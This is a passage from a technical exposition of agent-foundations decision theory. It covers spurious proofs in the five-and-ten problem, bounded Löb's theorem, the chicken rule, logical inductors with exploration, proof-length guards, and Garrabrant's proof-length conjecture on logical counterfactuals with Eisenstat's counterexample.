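The same construction works for any action. Suppose we add an action 3 that pays 0, and Q looks only for a proof that action 3 is best and pays 0. If Q finds one, A returns 3, U returns 0, and the claim that every other action pays at most 0 is vacuously true. As before, Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Slepnev concludes that an agent cannot rely on just any source of valid proofs, since valid proofs can make it take arbitrary actions.

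When proofs are generated freely and checked by a small trusted kernel, the kernel can protect mathematicians from an untrustworthy prover because the prover's choice of proof doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. This strategy is limited for an agent that acts on whatever proof it receives, because the prover's choice can then affect whether the theorem is true.

Q is an idealised program, since searching all proofs takes exponential time. Slepnev looked for a faster version that would write down the self-referential proof directly, but did not find one.

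### A longer computation in the better branch

Slepnev argues that a well-meaning designer could build something like Q by accident, even though Q looks malicious. If U is changed to run a long, complicated computation before it returns 10, the intended proof that action 2 is best gets longer because it has to establish what happens in that branch. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on that branch. It needs only the facts that A returns 1 when it receives the proof and that U then returns 5.

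Suppose the intended proof originally takes 300 symbols and the spurious one takes 20,000. If it takes a million symbols to write out the computation, the intended proof grows to about 1,000,300 symbols and the spurious one barely changes. This is the crossover again. Demski and Garrabrant make the same observation about the five-and-ten problem, that spurious proofs stay short as the universe gets harder to predict. (The computation has to be one whose outcome has no short proof. If a few lines can show that it finishes and that U then returns 10, the intended proof stays short.)

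To save time, a designer might have the searcher begin with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. In the changed world, action 1 comes first. The searcher looks for any proof that action 1 is best, and moves on to action 2 only if it finds none within some generous limit. During this first stage it behaves like Q. If X has a proof within the limit, the searcher finds either that proof or an earlier one that also favours action 1. Either way A returns 1, which makes X true. The Löbian argument then applies, provided the limit is large enough for the spurious proof.

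The designer's rule ranks actions by expected proof length and then searches for proofs about one action at a time. The search therefore cannot find the intended proofs for action 2 during the first stage, so length alone does not explain why it finds a spurious proof first. Slepnev gives no lengths for actual proofs, and says only that such a searcher may end up with a spurious one.

He also considers a version in which the long computation ends with a payoff of 0 instead of 10. Action 1, which yields 5, is now the right choice, and the agent takes it. But it may still do so because of the spurious proof, which is as short as before, while an intended proof has to show that the long branch yields no more than 5. The agent would take action 1 whether that branch yielded 0 or 10, so someone who tested it only with the payoff of 0 would see a correct choice backed by a valid proof and no sign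 that the agent had ignored the alternative.

### Going through every proof in order of length

A reader commenting on Slepnev's post asked whether an agent with an honest searcher could also fail. If A goes through all proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best, could someone design a world in which that first proof is spurious?

The Löbian argument does not carry over directly. It needs the premise that if X has a proof, A acts on X, but A might now find a shorter proof in favour of action 2. PA would therefore have to prove that no such rival has a shorter proof. A short contradiction in PA would give a rival a short proof by explosion, so this amounts to proving a finite consistency statement, and the shortest proof of such a statement is about as long as the contradictions it rules out. A spurious proof of n symbols that used this route would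 have to contain a consistency proof of roughly n symbols. The known bounds leave little room for such a spurious proof, but do not rule it out.

One commenter tried to avoid the problem by making U also search for proofs, up to some very large length N, before it returns a payoff. The commenter expected that any proof about the branch with payoff 10 would have to show that U's search fails, which should take more than N symbols, while the length of a proof about action 1 need not depend on N.

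In one attempt, U searched for a proof of X. If it found one, it gave 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, finding a proof of X makes X true whatever A does, so by a Löbian argument U finds one for every agent. As the commenter recognised, the agent has not been fooled, because action 1 is the best choice in that world.

The last attempt uses a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, here called PA+. U searches PA+ for a proof of T, the statement "A() = 1". If it finds one within N symbols, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for any other action. If not, it pays 10 for action 2 and 0 for any other. The agent A still searches in PA. The argument that A returns 1 uses two more statements:

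- S: for some u, if A() = 1 then U() = u, and if A() is not 1 then U() is less than u.
- R: for some action a other than 1 and some u, if A() = a then U() = u, and if A() is not a then U() is at most u.

S is supposed to mean that action 1 is strictly best, and R that some other action is at least as good as the rest. The commenter then reasons in PA+:

1. If U finds a proof of T, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else, so S is true.
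2. If S is true, R is false.
3. If R is false, PA does not prove R, because PA is consistent.
4. PA can check U's search and repeat step 1, so if U finds a proof of T, PA proves S.
5. In that case PA proves S and does not prove R. A therefore acts on a proof in favour of action 1, and T is true.
6. So if PA+ proves T, T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA+ proves T.

A reply questioned step 2 with a counterexample. Suppose A() = 2 and U() = 0. Then R is true, with a = 2 and u = 0. S is also true, with u = 1, because its first half is vacuously true and 0 is less than 1. The commenter did not answer, and no one settled the question.

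S and R are both true whatever values A and U return, so the flaw is worse than the reply suggests. If A returns an action other than 1, that action and its actual payoff make R true. If A returns 1, then a = 2 with any large enough u makes R true, since "if A() = 2 then U() = u" is vacuously true. Similar choices of u make S true in both cases. Step 2 therefore always fails. The commenter read the conditionals as comparisons between payoffs, which is the same mistake the agent's designer makes.

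Without S and R, the argument needs the consistency of PA+ to rule out the case where U finds a proof of T but A's first proof favours action 2. In that case A returns 2, and PA can confirm this by running A, so PA+ proves both that A() = 1 and that A() = 2. But PA+ cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Step 6 also has a smaller gap, because U searches only proofs up to length N, while the ordinary form of Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length.

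Even a correct version of the construction would not show whether a search in order of length can return a spurious proof in a world that pays every agent the same for the same action. Once U has found its proof, it does pay 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else, so a proof that action 1 is best would describe the payoffs accurately. The agent would lose money because U pays less to agents whose choice of action 1 it can predict.

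### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Real programs have to stop searching at some point, and it isn't obvious that the Löbian arguments still work when they do. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Andrew Critch considers FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself and searches only proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. It can show that if there is a proof within this limit that it cooperates, then it cooperates. But Löb's theorem requires the same implication for a proof of any length, and a proof of 10²⁰⁰ symbols would be too long for FairBot to find.

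Critch closed this gap in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, together with a length limit f(k) that grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k. The limit f(k) = k is enough. Roughly,

if PA proves, for every large k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

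The number k is needed because a short proof can refer to a huge limit. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits to write. Once p(k) has a general proof in PA for all large k, substituting a particular number into it proves that case and adds symbols in proportion to the number of digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit and fits within it when k is large enough.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose agent A searches all proofs of up to k symbols, and let p(k) be the statement that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 0. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, A finds it and takes the $5, which makes p(k) true. PA can verify this for every k, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, PA proves p(k) for large k, and the proof is short enough for A to find. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has limited time, so the bounded theorem justifies their conclusion, rather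 than Löb's original one. An agent whose limit is too small to reach a spurious proof takes the $10 by default, and raising the limit far enough makes it take the $5 instead.

In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing resources do not cause the strange behaviour. Critch published the result in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), which presents it as applying to theorem provers and formal verification software. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem under a weaker assumption and uses Lean to check games between proof-searching programs.

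The same mechanism can give a good result. DupocBot, a version of FairBot with a length limit, cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when k is large, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by the bounded theorem, such a proof exists. This proof also depends on programs that act on it, but it is not degenerate, because the designer wanted programs that cooperate when they can prove that doing so is safe.

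The bounded theorem does not fill the gap for an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length. The theorem requires the premise that a proof of p(k) within the limit would make p(k) true, and that premise fails if the agent might act on some other proof first. The theorem covers both Q with a large enough limit and the searcher that tries one action at a time, because neither lets a proof for another action interrupt its search.

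## How the order of the proof search decides what an agent does

When an agent searches proofs from shortest to longest, a proof's length determines when the agent reaches it, so it is hard to tell whether length or order decides what the agent does. Benson-Tilsen separates the two with an agent that has access to every proof at once. Proof length then makes no difference, and the agent's choice depends on the true payoffs and the order in which it checks possible payoffs.

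### An agent with an oracle

The agent has a provability oracle, an imaginary device that answers in one step whether PA proves a given statement. It knows its own code and the code of the world. The world pays a fixed amount for each action, however the agent came to choose it, and PA can prove what each action pays. The actions have numbers, and for each action the agent has a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. It follows three steps:

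1. For each action, go down the list and ask the oracle about each payoff: does PA prove "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff"?
2. Store the first payoff that gets a yes, and go on to the next action.
3. Take the action with the highest stored payoff. In a tie, take the action with the higher number.

With the oracle, the agent finds whatever is provable, and because the list is fixed, PA can prove which question comes first. The five-and-ten argument can therefore move from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof".

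For each action, let u be the true payoff and f the payoff that the agent checks first. The agent always stores one of these two:

- If PA proves that the agent will not take the action, then "if the agent takes this action, it gets f" is vacuously true and provable. The first question gets a yes, so the agent stores f.
- If PA does not prove this, the agent stores u. PA proves that the action pays u, and if it also proved that the action pays something else, the two statements together would show that the agent does not take the action.

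The rest of the list has no effect on what the agent does.

### The safe action

Let us say that one action's payoff beats another's if it is higher, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. Benson-Tilsen's theorem uses three definitions, which apply to any two actions i and k:

- k is **above** i if uₖ beats uᵢ. Otherwise k is below i.
- k **dominates** i if uₖ and fₖ both beat fᵢ.
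- k is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

Domination is the condition under which a prediction would come true because PA proved it. If PA proved that the agent will not take i, the agent would store fᵢ for i and either uₖ or fₖ for k. If uₖ and fₖ are both greater than fᵢ, the agent would pass over i, as predicted.

The theorem is that the agent takes the one safe action. To see why, suppose it takes k. PA proves only true statements, so it does not prove that the agent avoids k, and the agent has stored uₖ.

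1. No action dominates k. If one did, a proof that the agent avoids k would make the agent avoid k. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it would prove that the agent avoids k, which is false.
2. Now take any action i above k. The agent cannot have stored uᵢ, because uᵢ beats uₖ and the agent would have preferred i to k. It must have stored fᵢ, and uₖ must beat fᵢ.
3. PA can verify that the agent stores fᵢ. If fᵢ beat fₖ, a proof that the agent avoids k would make it store fₖ for k and then pass over k in favour of i. By Löb's theorem, PA would again prove something false. So fₖ beats fᵢ, and k dominates i.

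The agent therefore takes a safe action. Only one action is safe, because for any two actions, the lower is safe only if it dominates the upper, and the upper is safe only if the lower does not dominate it.

### Five dollars or ten, in three orders

Suppose action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, so action 2 is better. The agent takes action 1 if action 1 dominates action 2, and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 dominates if 5 and f₁ are both strictly greater than f₂, because ties go to action 2.

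| f₁ | f₂ | Does action 1 dominate action 2? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes, because 5 is higher than 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | No, because f₁ only ties with f₂ | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | No, because 5 is lower than 10 | 10 |

If the agent checks 5 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2, it acts on the usual spurious proof. It stores 5 for action 1 whatever PA proves, since 5 is also the true payoff. If PA proves that the agent avoids action 2, the agent stores 0 for action 2 and avoids it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent avoids action 2.

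Changing f₁ from 5 to 0 fixes the agent in an odd way. Given the same answers from the oracle, the agents with f₁ = 5 and f₁ = 0 would choose differently only if PA proved that the agent avoids both actions. PA would then be contradictory, since it also proves that the agent takes one of them. PA is consistent but cannot prove it, so when f₁ is 0, PA cannot rule out that the agent stores 0 for both actions and the tie sends it to action 2. This breaks the argument that if PA proved the agent avoids an action, the agent would avoid it.

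This rescue depends on luck. If action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5, an agent that checks the value 0 first for both actions chooses action 2 and gets 5, because action 2 now dominates action 1 by winning the tie. If the agent checks 10 first for both, it still gets 10.

These agents face the same world and use the same proof system, but the one that checks 5 and 0 first loses five dollars because of its search order alone. Proof length cannot explain the difference, because the oracle's answers do not depend on it.

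### Checking the highest payoff first

Benson-Tilsen's corollary concerns a designer who knows which actions and payoffs are possible but not which action pays what. In that case, the only order that guarantees the best result starts, for every action, with the highest possible payoff or with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any payoff. Suppose instead that the lowest of the first-checked payoffs, fᵢ for action i, is below some possible payoff y. Another action might pay y, and it would then dominate action i, so the agent would never take i, however much i paid.

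The last step assumes that i could yield more than y, which fails in a small class of cases. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent checks 10 first for action 1 and 5 first for action 2. Action 2 never dominates action 1, since 5 does not beat 10. Action 1 dominates action 2 only if action 1 yields 10, and then the agent loses nothing by taking it. This order also guarantees the best result, though the corollary excludes it. The exception arises only when there is a highest payoff, the agent first checks a payoff just below it, and the tie rule is favourable, so it hardly weakens the advice to designers.

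Checking ∞ first amounts to a rule that Vladimir Nesov, who developed these agents with Slepnev, had proposed in 2011. Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once, which makes the proved statement false. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Since PA proves nothing false, it never proves that the agent will not take an action, and the agent never has to act on the rule.

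Putting ∞ at the top of every list has the same effect without a separate rule. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would store ∞ for that action and then take an action for which it had stored ∞. But the agent stores ∞ only for actions PA has proved it avoids, so PA would have proved something false. The equivalence is looser when the agent checks the highest real payoff instead. In the table's last row, PA proves that the agent avoids action 1, and the agent stores a spurious 10 for it. This is harmless because the tie goes to action 2, whose real payoff is 10.

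*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the explicit rule to Newcomb's problem. From the world's code alone, PA proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000. If PA also proved that this pays $42, it would prove that the agent does not take only the second box. The rule would then make the agent take only the second box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes only the second box. Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make PA inconsistent, then accepted a reader's correction that it would make PA unsound. PA cannot run a program that consults an oracle, so it might prove something false about the agent without also proving the opposite.

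### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It makes sure that PA cannot prove what it will do.

Part of the reply is that the agent loses less than it appears to. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov points out that the rule excludes only unconditional predictions, such as "I cooperate". Statements such as "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" can remain provable, and these are the statements an agent needs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a comment, Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being able to predict it given one's own decision, but not otherwise.

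Nesov also tried to extend the rule to other agents' decisions. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor, treat the prediction as settled and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the second box empty. Nesov's agent would take both boxes if it proved, early in its search, that the predictor expects it to take one. This rule is meant to keep the agent from learning the prediction too soon. The agent might then be simple enough for the predictor to foresee that it takes one box, but Nesov left the proof of this as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov had no complete answer.

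A second worry, which Benson-Tilsen leaves open, is that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. An agent that trusts PA completely would expect the rule never to apply and could take it for dead code. Deleting it would be a mistake, because the rule affects what PA can prove about the agent even though it never runs. But an agent that reasons only in PA could not prove that the rule never applies, because PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof, which would establish PA's own consistency.

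*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious proofs can get around the rule. In its example, an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. Brain scans might let us prove that the agent will picture 5 before we prove that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10 as well as 5, which is impossible, so we could prove that choosing 10 leads to any payoff at all. The essay makes the same argument about a perfect predictor, whose prediction might be provable before the choice is.

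This argument fails against an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then PA also proves that it does not choose 10. Under the rule, the agent chooses 10 if any such proof exists, so it would choose 10 and one of the premises would be false. The argument is stronger against an agent that checks only some proofs. The essay's other objection, that the rule is a hack that blocks one contradiction without providing a way to construct a counterfactual, stands either way.

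### Versions without a separate rule

Some later designs omit the explicit chicken rule. They use provability logic, which adds a symbol for "PA proves that" to ordinary logic, along with rules for reasoning with it. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate an agent with an oracle into this logic. In its simplest example, action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and takes action 2 otherwise.

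Let A mean "the agent takes action 1" and O mean "the world pays 10". The agent's code makes A equivalent to "PA proves that if A, then O". The world's code makes O equivalent to A. Substituting A for O makes A equivalent to "PA proves that if A, then A". PA proves this, so the agent takes action 1.

More generally, provability logic can solve such circular definitions as long as the agent's action appears on the right-hand side only inside "PA proves that". A computer can therefore work out what these agents would do, although no computer could run them.

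Another agent in the same tutorial finds every provable combination of action and outcome, then takes an action from the combination with the best outcome. Suppose PA proves that this agent avoids some action. Then PA also proves, vacuously, that the action leads to the best possible outcome. The agent therefore takes some action that provably leads to the best outcome, and since PA is sound, it gets that outcome. Spurious proofs can therefore exist only when the agent gets the best possible outcome anyway.

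An agent that tries outcomes from best to worst and acts on the first proof has the same protection. In effect, it follows Benson-Tilsen's advice to check the highest payoff first. The agent that collects everything can search in any order, because it keeps looking for other proofs about an action after finding one. Neither design refutes the corollary, which covers agents that store one payoff per action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *New report*, which limits it to "this class of simple agents".

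These designs keep the chicken rule's effect without its awkward extra clause, which an agent might otherwise delete. The agent still cannot prove that it will avoid an action unless it is already getting the best outcome.

### Agents with probabilities

An agent that is unsure about mathematics might assign probabilities to statements about its own action and take the action with the highest expected payoff. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking that action, which means dividing by the probability of taking it. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, that probability is zero and the expected payoff is undefined.

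The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Paul Christiano and others developed one framework for such beliefs. According to Benson-Tilsen, the rule may only raise the action's probability in this framework to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The division is then defined, but the agent bases its estimate for the action entirely on cases to which it gives almost no weight.

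A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested assuming that every copy of the agent has a small chance of acting at random. Slepnev replied that the copies would need to make the same random choices. For example, suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem normally takes both boxes, but the predictor's copy and the real copy each independently take one box by accident 1% of the time. When the real copy takes one box, the predictor's copy has still probably taken both, so taking one box is worth only 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, while taking both is worth $11,000. If the copies always had the same accident, taking one box would be worth $1,000,000 and taking both would be worth $1,000.

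The same difficulty affects logical inductors, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which traders bet on them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that uses one to choose between 5 and 10. One trader starts with most of the market's money and places bets that are void unless the agent takes a given action. The trader bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes the 5 but far too pessimistically on what happens if it takes the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The bets on the 10 are then void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

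The remedy here is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random a small fraction of the time. The pessimistic trader then loses money, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost every time. A bet conditional on the agent taking the 10 can lose money only if the agent does take it, so it isn't enough for the market to think that the agent might, as one commenter proposed. An agent with an oracle never has to act on the threat in the chicken rule, but an agent that explores does have to take bad actions, and if it makes many decisions, one of those actions could be disastrous.

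Exploration can also lead the agent to learn a worse policy. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that the agent will take the 5, but cannot tell when the agent will explore. The agent gets the amount it takes plus 100 times that probability. If it nearly always takes the 5, it gets about 105. When it explores and takes the 10, the prediction is the same, so it gets about 110. It therefore learns to take the 10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with little more than 10.

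Another commenter replied that agents with oracles do not need even the chicken rule, so the trouble with untaken actions may come from the approximation. This was conceded in the discussion for the five-and-ten problem, where a logical inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever PA has already proved would choose correctly. But logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions would yield and has to generalise from experience, so no proof is available to correct the pessimistic trader.

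### A guard for agents without an oracle

A real agent cannot determine in general whether PA proves that it will avoid an action, but it can search for such a proof for a limited time. Nesov's version requires knowing the length L of the intended proofs. In Newcomb's problem, for example, these proofs derive the payoff of each choice from the world's code, without using the agent's code. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length will have found them by length L, so it only has to avoid predicting its own action until then.

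Suppose L is 300 symbols and PA also has a spurious proof, of at most 300 symbols, that taking one box pays nothing. Combining it with the intended proof that one box pays $1,000,000 gives a proof, a little over 600 symbols long, that the agent does not take one box. If the agent first searches all proofs up to that length and takes any action it finds a proof it won't take, it takes one box, and PA has proved a falsehood. So no such spurious proof exists. This first search, the guard, has to extend slightly beyond 2L because it could miss the combined proof if it stopped at L.

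A commenter objected that the guard's limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent and so raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though not in his example. The designer needs a value of L that is still an upper bound once the guard is added.

Another design from 2012 lets the agent find L for itself:

1. Go through proofs from the shortest up until there is one for each action, stating what the action pays. Let L be the length of the longest of these.
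2. Search all proofs of up to 10^L symbols for one that the agent will not take some action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

The guard has to cover every action, including those that look bad after step 1. In the world where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, step 1 might find a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. The agent would then be about to take action 1, so it would need to defy the prediction that it will not take action 2.

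In a world this simple, the agent can't find such a spurious proof. A proof has to contain the statement it proves, which includes the world's code, so L is at least roughly the length of that code. If the code takes 100 symbols, step 2 covers proofs of up to at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The intended proof that action 2 pays 10 might take a few thousand. Combining it with the spurious proof gives a proof, well within the limit, that the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent would find this proof and take action 2, contradicting PA. The same argument works for Newcomb's problem and for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. But it depends on how the world's code is written, and may fail for a different program that always returns the same payoffs.

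PA does prove that this agent avoids action 1, because the agent stops after finitely many steps and a full record of its run is a proof of what it did. But that record includes the whole search in step 2, so it is too long for step 2 to find. The guard thus prevents the agent from predicting its own action before it acts.

A much smaller limit, such as L + 1, would catch a spurious proof that begins by showing that the agent avoids an action, because that first part is shorter than the whole proof. The larger limit also catches spurious proofs that take another route, like the one about the pictured number, as long as the limit is large enough for the search to combine them with the intended proof. But with fifty symbols to choose from, there are 50 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 10¹⁰⁰, so no physical machine could run step 2 as written.

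### When the guard is too short

The guard is no longer guaranteed to work when the intended proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. This could happen in a world like the one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where the better branch contains a long computation.

The guard still works when the computation is merely long. If the spurious proof takes 20,000 symbols and the intended one a million, step 2 covers both, because it searches proofs of up to 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ symbols. To defeat the guard, the computation would have to be so long, and so hard to summarise, that the intended proof exceeded 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ symbols. A short program can run for that long, so the world's code need not be large.

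Besides a gap in length, fooling the agent requires a short spurious proof that does not begin by proving that the agent avoids the better action. If it did, step 2 would find that part and make the agent take the action. The proof would have to establish a false-looking payoff in some other way, while every proof that the agent avoids the action remained longer than the guard's limit. The guard's designer thought that someone could probably construct such a malicious world, but had not found one.

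## Whether short proofs pick out the right counterfactuals

The guard works in simple worlds because the intended proof of an action's payoff is short there. That proof needs only the world's code, whereas a spurious proof must also establish what the agent will do. A short proof might therefore sometimes indicate the right counterfactual, and an agent could use proof length to judge what would happen if it took an action that it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein call such questions counterpossibles, because a deterministic program can't return anything but its actual output. They argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about needs an account of counterpossibles.

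### Garrabrant's conjecture

In May 2015, at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that a sentence ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of a sentence φ when "if φ then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ then not-ψ". When Peano arithmetic can refute φ, it proves both conditionals, so it makes sense to compare the lengths of their proofs.

Garrabrant kept the statement informal because nobody has a formal definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence". Such a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory. He gave examples instead. Whether or not P = NP, "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of "there is a fast algorithm for 3SAT", because 3SAT is among the hardest problems in NP. In Newcomb's problem, "the second box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one.

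He suggested that "much shorter" could mean half as long, until someone found a counterexample. The conjecture could instead require the longer proof's length to exceed some computable function of the shorter one's. But then no single pair of sentences could refute it, because a defender could always pick a faster-growing function. He also did not name a proof system. If he had chosen PA, for example, a critic could pick a case where PA has no proof of "if φ then not-ψ" but a stronger theory has a very short one, and where people reject ψ because of that short proof.

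Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be false, but they looked for a good counterexample without finding one, and began to call it "the Trolljecture". The conjecture handles the five-and-ten problem well. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" follows in a line or two from the world's code, while "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" needs a longer proof that reasons about the agent's own search.

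One participant also checked provable conditionals against three rules that causal counterfactuals satisfy. Provable conditionals always satisfy two of them. The third is reversibility: if φ and χ together lead to ψ, and φ and ψ together lead to χ, then φ alone leads to ψ. Reversibility fails when ψ and χ are the same sentence and φ has no bearing on it. This is a mild defect, and a reader doubted that logical counterfactuals should satisfy the rule.

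### A payoff that depends on PA's consistency

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, which he simplified in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The world U and the agent A are:

```
U():  if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
      if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0
      if A() = 2, return 5

A():  if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", return 1
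      otherwise, return 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems that taking action 1 would pay 10. PA nevertheless proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0":

1. Suppose A() = 1. By A's code, PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
2. PA can check that this proof exists and that A acts on it, so PA proves that A() = 1.
3. From steps 1 and 2, PA proves that U() = 10.
4. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
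5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
6. By U's code, U() = 0.

PA does not prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", because by steps 2 to 5 such a proof would make PA inconsistent. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Since "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" has a short proof and "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" has none, the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent in that case, as if PA's consistency depended on the agent's choice.

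Read strictly, Garrabrant's reservation about proof systems excludes this example. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" has a proof of a line or two, and that proof is why 0 looks wrong. But Eisenstat also gives a version in which A searches only proofs of up to n symbols, and there PA proves both conditionals. The six steps still work, and the limit lengthens the proof only because it has to mention n, so its length grows in proportion to log n.

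"If A() = 1 then U() = 10" now has no proof of up to n symbols, because A would find it and take action 1, and PA would again be inconsistent. PA can still prove this conditional by running A until the search fails and A returns 2, which makes the conditional vacuously true. This degenerate proof has to cover the whole search and would work just as well for a payoff of 7. In this world, therefore, the wrong answer has a much shorter proof than the right one.

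### From the action back to its cause

Eisenstat traces the fault to step 1, which infers from A() = 1 that the agent's search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but people don't reason this way about what an action would bring about. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand should not expect rain, even though a needle at "storm" is normally good evidence of rain.

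For ordinary causes, the standard way to handle this is with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To predict an intervention's effects, one cuts the arrows leading into the altered variable and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. Eisenstat's example shows that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logical statements.

He considered defending the short proof on the grounds that counterfactuals may depend on what the reasoner knows, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. But in that case PA should leave the payoff of action 1 undecided, whereas it proves that the payoff would be 0.

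Benja Fallenstein pointed to a similar failure in a world where action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it. The agent tries outcomes from best to worst and acts on the first proof it finds, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. PA can show that such an agent would take action 1 only if PA had proved that the agent would not. PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent takes action 2. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so a designer checking for conflicting or missing answers would find nothing wrong.

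### A value between 0 and 1

At a later workshop, Patrick LaVictoire, Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell revived the conjecture in a different form. They start from a set of assumptions S, which may contradict each other. The distance d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of φ is

v(φ) = d(not-φ) / (d(φ) + d(not-φ)).

If φ takes 200 symbols to prove and not-φ takes 19,800, φ has a value of 0.99. This value is meant to be something like the probability of φ in the imaginary situation that S describes.

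For Eisenstat's example, the assumptions are PA, the consistency of PA, and A() = 1. They contradict each other, since the first two imply that the agent takes action 2. U() = 10 still follows in a few lines from U's code. The shortest known proof of U() = 0 is much longer, because it has to prove Gödel's theorem to show that the agent takes action 2 if PA is consistent. So the payoff 10 gets a value near 1 and the payoff 0 gets a value near 0, which matches intuition. The general proposal adds a series of ever stronger consistency axioms to PA, and the right payoffs are expected to have high values once the series is long enough.

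A reader pointed out that this depends heavily on the choice of axioms. Mathematicians reuse theorems they have already proved, and they could add Gödel's theorem to the axioms. Suppose the proof of U() = 10 takes 200 symbols, and the extra axiom shortens the rival proof from 20,000 symbols to 600. The value of U() = 10 then falls from 0.99 to 0.75, even though the same sentences are provable.

A short contradiction among the assumptions also limits the values. If the shortest contradiction has length N, explosion gives every sentence a proof of length about N + 1, so every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). This range excludes almost nothing when N = 1,000, but it is only 0.25 to 0.75 when N = 2. A sentence gets a value of about one half if the shortest proofs of it and of its negation both use the contradiction, and this happens for more sentences when the contradiction is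 shorter.

This dependence on proof length might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is long, but hardly anything about what it would be like if 1 + 1 were 3. Yet before Russell's paradox was discovered, mathematicians reasoned sensibly from axioms for set theory that lead to a contradiction in a few lines, because nobody had noticed the contradiction. The distance d is the length of the shortest proof that exists, not of the first one a reasoner would find. The same reader proposed measuring distance relative to a particular search algorithm, which would make counterfactuals depend on search order.

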